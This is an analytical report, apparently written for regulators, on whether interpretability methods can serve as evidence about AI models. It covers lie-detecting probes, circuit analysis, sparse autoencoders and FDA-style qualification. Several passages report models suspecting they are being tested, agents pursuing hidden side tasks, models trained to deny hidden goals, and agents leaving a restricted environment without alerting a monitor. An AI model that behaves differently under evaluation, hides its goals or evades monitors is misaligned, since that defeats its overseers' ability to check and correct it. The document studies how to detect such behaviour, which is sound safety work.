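Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. This weakens the obvious way to justify a limit on flagged reasons, which is to compare probe scores with behaviour in tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from pre-release tests of models including Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release version considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test.

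A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. If it does act on it, the effect could be large. Suppose a recruitment tool gives false reasons for 2% of its rankings when it doesn't suspect a test, and for none when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will find about 8 false reasons in 10,000 rankings. Employers, whose applications contain no hint of a test, will get about 200 in the same number of rankings.

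Models other than Claude also show test awareness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models in the same test managed only six-minute problems. Another test measured whether agents could leave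 a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

Anthropic already uses internal measurements to study test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even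 in which direction. The 43% doesn't show how common awareness is either, because a score from 2 to 5 can mean weak evidence or clear awareness that affected nothing. To measure the effect, an auditor could weaken the internal signal of awareness, rerun the test and compare the model's behaviour.

### What the FIBS probes learned from

The most extensive evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, which defines a knowing falsehood based on what the model believes. Its training set, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Each family covers a different topic or type of conversation and has at most 8,000 transcripts, so none dominates.

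About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. A typical one contains an answer that is true or false, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so a probe can't succeed by associating either word with deception. Another 18% contain lies that models wrote, for example in deception games or under pressure from a user. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant that misreports a tool's output.

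The researchers trained four types of probe on this data. The sizes and scores below are for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

| Probe | What it reads | How it reaches a score | Learned numbers | AUROC on held-out FIBS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, six layers | Averages one linear probe per layer | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | One token, six layers | Averages one small neural network per layer | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
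| EFC (early-fusion covariance) | The final exchange, six layers | Uses average activations and how they vary together across tokens | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | The final exchange, six layers | Runs a small transformer across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The first two AUROCs are averages over the single-layer probes, so the full ensembles may do somewhat better.

Most of the data is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any written reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of the text, so the probes mostly learned from a model reading lies it had not written. The labels also depend on AI, because the researchers used language models to filter them. They compared the labels with Claude Fable 5's judgements and estimated that 0.74% are wrong, or about 1,200 transcripts. That estimate would leave out any wrong label that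 Claude Fable 5 agreed with.

### Agents with a hidden task

The more demanding tests ran AI agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two simulated environments where agents use software tools. In some runs the agent had only an ordinary task, while in others its instructions also included a hidden task that the user had not asked for. There were 700 runs per agent in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in BashArena. Claude Haiku 5.5 read the steps and marked where work on the hidden task began, and the researchers counted that step and all later ones as positive cases. They scored each step with a follow-up question, as in their other tests.

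For comparison, the researchers had language models read each agent's actions and rate how suspicious they looked. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best of these text monitors. The leads are small, and on SHADE-Arena the probes were ahead on only two of the three largest agents. The text monitors also did not see the agents' reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning might have beaten the probes, but the researchers left such monitors out because they expect future models' writing to reveal less.

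The differences are larger at a fixed threshold. On Qwen3.5-397B, with a threshold that flagged 1% of the innocent steps in SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73% of the steps after the hidden task began, while the agent monitoring its own transcript caught 30%. Across the two environments, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model acting as the monitor. Another of the four probe types caught only 22% in SHADE-Arena, although all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on this agent. A technical file that gave only the AUROC would not show that difference.

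The best type of probe varied between agents. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, another large model, the linear ensemble caught the most, at 46%, and the EFC probe caught the least, at 29%. On Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest agent, no probe caught more than 14%. An assessor therefore couldn't accept a type of probe just because it had worked well on a different model.

*Telling FIBS* concludes that the probes outperformed every text monitor that reads only actions, but its detailed results are more mixed. Some commercial monitors refused requests or were blocked by their providers, and the paper counted these cases as the highest possible suspicion. This happened to Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.8% of Qwen3.5-397B's innocent steps, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 1%, and it scored zero. With false positives limited to 5% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the Claude Haiku 5.5 monitor caught 89% of the positive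 steps and the best probe caught 79%. The probes' clearest advantage is that they need little extra computation, since a probe with a few million parameters can run on activations that the agent computes anyway.

False positives remain a problem. The researchers set each threshold on the benign steps of the same scenarios they tested, so the false positive rate could be higher on new scenarios. On BashArena's long runs, a general question produced too many false alarms, so they switched to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That question suits a test in which some agents have a hidden side task, but an auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model would find it harder to choose a question.

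These experiments also measure detection rather than prediction. Steps before the hidden task began counted as negative, even though the agent already had its hidden instructions, so an early warning from a probe would have counted as a false positive. The results support using a probe to detect sabotage in progress, but they don't show that a high score in a laboratory predicts sabotage by the same model six months after release.

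### The same denial from two models

One experiment gives a stronger reason to measure internal representations. The researchers asked two model organisms whether they had a particular hidden goal, and both denied it. One had been trained to pursue that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a text monitor would have had no basis for telling the denials apart. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on similar data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

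The pair comes from a group of eight model organisms, each with its own hidden goal. The axial probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them and between 0.81 and 0.83 for two. The eighth was the maths model, whose training may not have given it the intended belief.

However, a much simpler measurement did about as well. After a denial, the researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". A model might answer "Yes" whether or not it had lied, but give "No" a probability of 3% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest denial. This comparison needs no activations, and its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The probe therefore added little here beyond the model's outputs, which are the baseline CAISI's question suggests. On the agent tasks, though, the best probe caught more than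 this comparison did on each of the three largest agents.

The choice of examples also made the hidden-goal test easier. The test included only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. This makes the labels more trustworthy but excludes lies that the reasoning did not reveal, the ones an inspector would most want a probe to catch.

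Two further tests used beliefs that the researchers had not trained into the models. In the first, a hint led a model to change an answer it had given consistently. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe and the "No"/"Yes" comparison both detected the change almost perfectly. In the second, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, and all four probes reached at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label which answers were deceptive and dropped those it was unsure about. A regulator would also have to deal with these unclear answers.

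### Where looking inside added little

An earlier study of hidden goals, *"Did you lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It built seven of the eight model organisms and found probes ineffective on them. The FIBS study later got good results on most of the same models using larger probes and more varied training data, so the earlier failure doesn't show that the models' activations lacked the information. An assessor therefore can't treat a probe's failure to detect lying as evidence of honesty unless that same probe has detected similar lies before.

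AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests a whole investigation instead of a single detector. It consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent uses various tools to try to identify each model's hidden behaviour. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside, especially those that use another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful.

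The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. A FIBS probe is used to answer a narrow question that somebody has already chosen, such as whether a particular denial is a lie, whereas the AuditBench agent has to work out what to ask. An authority therefore has more reason to expect help from a probe if it suspects the recruitment tool of giving false reasons than if it wants to know whether anything at all is wrong with the tool.

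Natural language autoencoders seem better suited to an open question, because they describe activations in English. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector $h$ into a written explanation, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into a vector $h'$. Training reduces

$$1-\cos(h,h')$$

so an explanation is good if it leads back to nearly the same direction. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that this objective never requires an explanation to rule anything out. An explanation might say that the model is "assessing an applicant with two years of experience" when the application lists eight. If most of $h$ encodes the fact that the model is assessing an applicant, the wrong number costs very little.

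Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor in one published pair of networks could identify the correct explanation of an activation. Unlike a human reader, the reconstructor could compare each explanation with the actual activations. In the easy test, the alternatives were explanations taken from other conversations, and it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. In the hard test, the alternative was a fluent rewrite with one false claim, and it chose the true version 60.2% of the time over 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

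Rewording the explanations in plain English made little difference, so they had not drifted into a private code. The false claims were also the easiest kind to check, because each concerned something in the conversation itself. The experiment did not cover claims about what a model plans or intends, which an oversight body would care about most. One small study of one pair of networks can't settle the value of the method, but it is a good reason not to quote such an explanation in a technical file as a finding about the model.

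The paper explains several of these results by arguing that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. The probes' lead in AUROC was about one point on the agents' actions, which leave evidence in the transcript. With the identical denials, the text offered no such evidence, and the probe's advantage over any reader of the text was close to the maximum possible.

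Probes can also respond to the wrong thing. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but found that its probes partly fired on talk about deception, even when nobody was deceiving anyone. In the recruitment tool, such a probe might flag an honest reason because it mentions an applicant's ten years as a fraud investigator. The company could check for this by adding honest reasons about fraud, lying and security to the test data and seeing whether the false-positive rate rises.

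Many interpretability studies still lack rigorous comparisons with simpler methods, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a benchmark on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, where prompting and further training often worked better than methods based on internals. Steering is a different task from detection, but reporting a method without comparing it to the simplest alternative would mislead an assessor in either case. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's mechanisms are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

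### When most alarms are false

Even a probe that passes all these comparisons can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. In the test with identical denials, the probe caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest replies. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a lie, then at those rates the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies in 100,000 conversations. It would also flag 3% of the other 99,900 conversations, or 2,997. Of the 3,091 alarms, 94 would be real, or about 3%.

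In general, if $r$ is the share of bad cases caught (the recall), $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of all cases that are bad, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

With the same probe, the result depends heavily on $\pi$:

| Bad cases | Real alarms per 100,000 conversations | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
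| 1 in 2 | 47,000 | 1,500 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,400 | 2,700 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Research datasets often contain equal numbers of lies and honest replies, as in the first row. A company's ordinary traffic is probably closer to the last two rows. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall, for half the alarms to be real.

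The probe could still save a safety team a lot of work. By reading 3% of the conversations, the team would find 94% of the lies. A second check would help further if its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's. If it had the same error rates, about 88 real cases and 90 false ones would be flagged by both. A second probe trained on the same data would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so a person or a text monitor would be better.

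An alarm from the probe is much weaker as evidence about a single case. An employer who rejected the tool's advice whenever the probe fired would usually be rejecting an honest reason. A court that saw only the "94%" figure might think that most of the rejected reasons were dishonest.

False positives also matter for a limit on the overall rate. This probe would flag 3% of a completely honest tool's reasons, so the tool would fail a 1% limit. The recruitment company's own probe flagged 90 reasons in 10,000, so its false-positive rate on those reasons can't be much above 0.9%. At a rate of 0.5%, about 50 of the 90 flags would be false, and at 0.9% nearly all of them could be. The company can't tell how many false reasons its tool gives until it measures the probe's false-positive rate on reasons known to be honest, and that measurement will have its own confidence interval.

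### Accepting an indirect measure for one use

Medical regulators have long had to decide when an indirect measure is good enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. Irregular heartbeats predicted deaths among untreated patients, but a drug's effect on them was a poor guide to whether it saved lives.

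The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for accepting biomarkers, which are measurable characteristics that indicate something about a biological process, a disease or the response to a treatment. The procedure is called biomarker qualification. Whoever proposes a biomarker must state its context of use, meaning what it will measure, in whom and for what decision. They submit a letter of intent, then a qualification plan, then a full package of evidence. Once the FDA has qualified the biomarker, any drug developer can rely on it for that use without justifying it again.

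The FDA qualified total kidney volume in this way in 2016, for an inherited disease in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. Developers may use it, together with a patient's age and kidney function, to select patients whose kidneys are likely to get worse quickly, so that a trial can show sooner whether a drug works. The qualification does not cover using a smaller kidney as proof that the drug works, which is a different context of use and would need different evidence.

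A similar statement for a probe might be, "For this version of this model, on software tasks, a score above this threshold may be used to select agent transcripts for human review." The FIBS results reasonably support such a claim for some large open-weight models, if somebody confirms the false-positive rate on real work. They give much less support for "a score below this threshold shows that the model is safe to sell", because nobody has yet shown that low scores before release predict good behaviour afterwards. This approach would let a regulator accept the first use and refuse the second without deciding whether probes work in general.

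The procedure would need some changes for AI. The FDA qualifies a biomarker, such as kidney volume, rather than a particular test for it, and kidney volume exists whichever scanner a hospital uses. A probe score depends on the method used to produce it, so a qualification would have to name the probe. Providers may also update their models every few months, whereas human kidneys stay much the same from one trial to the next, so at least some of the evidence would have to be gathered again after each update. A metric can also stop being a reliable sign of unsafe behaviour once developers train models against it, because a model may learn to avoid the signal instead of the behaviour. A qualification could therefore require providers to declare whether they had used the metric in training.

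## Whether different analysts and training runs get the same result

When a qualification names the probe, everyone uses the same instrument. But many internal metrics have no fixed instrument, because each analyst searches for a circuit or trains a sparse autoencoder from scratch and makes many small choices. An authority has little reason to act on one analyst's conclusion if a second competent analyst would draw a different one about the same model.

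### One model analysed in 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens with circuits. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, a model released in 2019, finishes sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink, and treated the model as 156 components joined by 32,491 connections. A circuit-finding program estimates how much the model's answer would change if a connection carried a different value, then keeps the connections that matter most. The analyst must choose the replacement value, how to score the change and how good a circuit has to be. Mahale listed seven such choices, took each option from a published implementation and combined the options in a grid.

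Mahale registered the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for either outcome. The plan had 18,480 combinations, or "specifications". One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, inside the software library's own code, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the threshold, so 7,561 specifications produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a structured statement for an Annex IV file. Annex IV probably doesn't require such a statement, but the same question arises for any internal finding that a provider chooses to file. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits. The main version of the statement, meant for people who oversee the system, records whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate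 or distributed.

The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, then

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, accounted for 41.1%, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, for 28.5%. An assessor who received both statements would have contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in the same model.

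Standardising any one choice helps only a little:

| Choice | What it decides | Options | Flip rate if everyone chooses the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to judge a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | What kind of value replaces the normal one | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | How to score each connection | 6 that ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How good the circuit must be, and so how large | 3 | 70.7% |
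| Corruption | Which altered prompts supply the replacement values | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | How the test sentences are worded | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | Which test sentences are drawn | 5 | 73.1% |

Circuit size matters more than any of these. In this study, the threshold rule determined the size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. With size also removed from the statement, so that it named only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour happens.

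A standard could prescribe a circuit size, but analysts might then agree even if their circuits revealed nothing about the model. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and so did random sets of the same size, because sets that large touch every component. Random circuits had a lower overall flip rate (67.7%) than real ones, but only because the large random circuits always agreed. At equal sizes, real circuits flipped less often than random ones (27.5% against 42.3%), so they do contain information about the model, though not enough for two analysts to count on agreeing.

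The 73.2% flip rate depends partly on which specifications produced a circuit. Almost every specification that used the comprehensiveness metric produced one, compared with 22% of those that used the sufficiency metric. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The choice of cut-offs between sparse, moderate and distributed matters less, since other cut-offs gave flip rates between 70% and 77%.

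A bigger limitation is that the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with success criteria fixed in advance. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Pythia-160m is also small, so even a successful replication would provide little evidence about the models that regulators worry about.

### A rule for what a provider may file

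Interpretability researchers have been asking for ways to check one another's findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, from which experts could distil guidelines for auditors. They don't intend the guidelines to be a definitive checklist. Barez and colleagues also report calls for the field to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims.

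Mahale proposes something closer to a pass mark. A statement is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if the share of specifications that lead to the commonest statement, $\pi^*$, satisfies

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose ten analysts examine the recruitment tool's model, each with different but defensible settings. Four report a distributed circuit in early layers, three report a sparse one in late layers, and the other three each report something else. The most common statement has the support of 40% of the analysts, close to Mahale's result. Mahale set tolerances of 20%, 10% and 5% in advance, which here would require eight, nine and ten analysts to agree, respectively. The company could not file the statement at any of these tolerances.

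This approach is attractive to a regulator because nobody has to decide which analyst is right. The provider lists the defensible settings with a citation for each, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports how many of the specifications agree. But the most lenient of the three tolerances allows more disagreement than it seems to. If eight of the ten analysts agree, 28 of the 45 pairs are within that group. At least 16 of the other 17 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is at least about 36%.

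A provider could also pass by making the statement vague. "The behaviour involves several layers" would be true of nearly every circuit, so an assessor would learn nothing from it. The provider could also pad the list of settings with options that hardly differ. Mahale's protocol does not require a comparison with random circuits, but an assessor should ask for one, because the study shows that very large circuits would pass the rule perfectly and so would random ones. Agreement is only a minimum requirement, as the hibiscus test showed.

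### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Two circuits can look different and still describe the same computation. A component of a model can often pass on information by several routes, and a program that removes unnecessary connections has to keep one of them. A small change in the data may change which one it keeps.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from repeat runs on the same band overlapped by 0.80 in the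 smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, which might suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

The models apparently don't use a different mechanism for each band. Connections found in only one band improved performance on all bands about equally. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also didn't disrupt the task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected two mechanisms in those models.

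Mahale responds to this objection by comparing which test sentences each circuit gets right. On average, two circuits gave the same verdict (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of sentences. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, because the observed agreement was 60.3% and chance alone would produce about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

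That conclusion holds for the whole collection, but many of the circuits are poor. A third have only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about half of the sentences, no better than guessing between the two names. These circuits probably don't capture any mechanism. By contrast, Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. Mahale's largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences. Their kappa was still close to zero because their few mistakes fell on different sentences, which could be noise. Both studies may therefore be right. Published settings often produce bad circuits that have little in common, while good circuits may perform the same function with different structures.

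Neither result would help a provider who wants to file one circuit as the explanation of a behaviour. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit several times and keeping only the connections found in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their tests. They also warn that a common way of scoring circuits keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit switched on, including connections the program had removed. This inflated accuracy by up to 85 points, so an assessor who reads that a circuit "recovers 95% of performance" should ask which connections were on.

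### Too many right answers, or too little data

Repeating the extraction helps only if the results are scattered around one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for cases in which there isn't one. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then explained each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons. On average, about 536 assignments per circuit fitted the activations. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations of the same simple behaviour, most of them incompatible with one another.

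Statisticians call this non-identifiability. More data cannot resolve it, because all 85 circuits already give the right answer every time. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

The problem may be milder in language models, which are very different from these networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

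Whether it matters that analysts find different circuits for the same behaviour depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions, so physicists do not have to choose between them. Similarly, a safety team that wants to predict or suppress a behaviour can use whichever circuit works. But if an employer rejected a job applicant, and one valid circuit traced her ranking to her experience while another traced it to a gap in her employment, the employer could not honestly present either as the reason.

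Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a more ordinary cause of disagreement, the limited set of examples analysts work from. They used the bootstrap, which makes a new dataset of the same size by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by 0.561, which is about the overlap between two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72. Rewording the prompts or generating new examples had less effect, with overlaps of about 0.8.

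Part of this variation is real. Even when the researchers calculated a connection's effect exactly, it varied from one input to the next, with a standard deviation about half its average. With the fast approximations that most analysts use, the standard deviation was larger than the average. The results also depended on the settings. On one task, two configurations found circuits of 28 and 10 connections with similar error rates (19% and 20%) but only three connections in common.

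The paper suggests, as a tentative minimum, calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 89. The largest model in the copying study would probably fail this test, even though its circuits performed alike. The threshold is therefore better suited to claims about which connections matter than to claims about what the model does.

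When a circuit changes from run to run, an assessor can't tell from that alone whether the analysis used too little data or whether more than one circuit is correct. A standard can address a lack of data by requiring more examples. If several circuits are correct, it needs a convention, such as always reporting the connections that most runs agree on.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed leads to a different dictionary of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, so that only the starting numbers differed. Each SAE had 16,384 features. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity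 of at least 0.7 with it, which corresponds to an angle of about 46° or less. For each feature, the reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other SAEs in which feature } i \text{ reappears}}{95}$$

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. For a metric based on one feature, such as "flattery", the average is therefore less useful than that feature's own rate.

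Unstable features have less effect on the model's predictions. The researchers switched off random groups of each kind, and the stable groups had a much larger effect even though the unstable groups were four times as large, to account for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also respond more often to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

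A feature with a convincing explanation may still fail to reappear when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some features still scored well on automatic interpretability, but hardly any were stable across training runs. A provider who submits a feature with a plausible name as evidence should therefore report how often it reappears.

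Longer training doesn't remove the instability. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE makes more difference. The oldest type had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for the type in the main experiment. A third type, JumpReLU, explained 90%, and about 4% of its features were unstable, so a standard that required stability would not necessarily reduce accuracy much.

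The figure of 0.75 also depends on what counts as a match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used a stricter rule that required a feature to match both in how the SAE detects it and in how the SAE writes it back. On a small Pythia model, less than 2% of features passed across three seeds. Adding a penalty on large weights during training raised this to about 35%, but it also stopped most of the dictionary's features from working, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one configuration. The number of shared features therefore rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

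In each of these experiments, a single team used a single dataset. Two laboratories would probably also differ in their data, dictionary size and other settings, so their features are likely to match less well.

### Subspaces, neurons or a published dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed, but together they occupy much the same subspace of activation space in every run. The seed seems to determine how the SAE divides up that subspace rather than where the subspace is.

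If one surveyor measures positions along axes pointing east and north, and another along axes pointing north-east and north-west, they will give the same tree different coordinates. A tree 3 m east and 4 m north of a post is at (3, 4) for the first surveyor and at about (4.95, 0.71) for the second. Both still find that the tree is 5 m from the post, because $3^2+4^2=25$ and $4.95^2+0.71^2\approx 25$. Similarly, two laboratories could disagree about every feature in a subspace and agree on how much of an activation lies within it.

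A standard that named subspaces would give more consistent results but lose detail, because measuring how much of a representation lies in a subspace doesn't show its direction there. If the subspace contains both flattery and ordinary politeness, the metric can't separate them. The subspace in the study also has an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, so it could hardly serve as a measure of any one property. Somebody would first have to find a narrow subspace tied to a property a regulator cares about and show that it reappears across training runs.

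Neurons require no separate training because they are the hidden units of the model's own MLP blocks. Anyone with the same weights and input text gets practically the same reading. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to unrelated things, but that view is changing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable and that researchers can study them directly. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), calls neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

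Work at Anthropic suggests the same thing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which look unrelated, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

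In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This makes it harder to describe a whole large model neuron by neuron, but it matters less for a metric that uses a few neurons to detect one property.

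Using such a metric usually means losing some accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The metric also still depends on the analyst's judgement, because the neurons have to be chosen. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose them, and another analyst's agent might pick different ones. Like a probe, a list of neurons is specific to one model.

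A standard for a single version of a model could get agreement without limiting itself to subspaces or neurons. It could name a published SAE, including its weights, just as it could name a published probe. Nobody would retrain anything, so differences between seeds would no longer matter. The chosen feature could still be a fluke of one training run, and how often it reappears in other runs helps to show whether it is. A stable feature from a published SAE seems the better choice where the SAE detects the property well, and a fixed list of neurons where it doesn't or where no SAE exists. In a standard for many models, the full variation between training runs and analysts returns, because no single instrument fits every model.

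### The same request on another day

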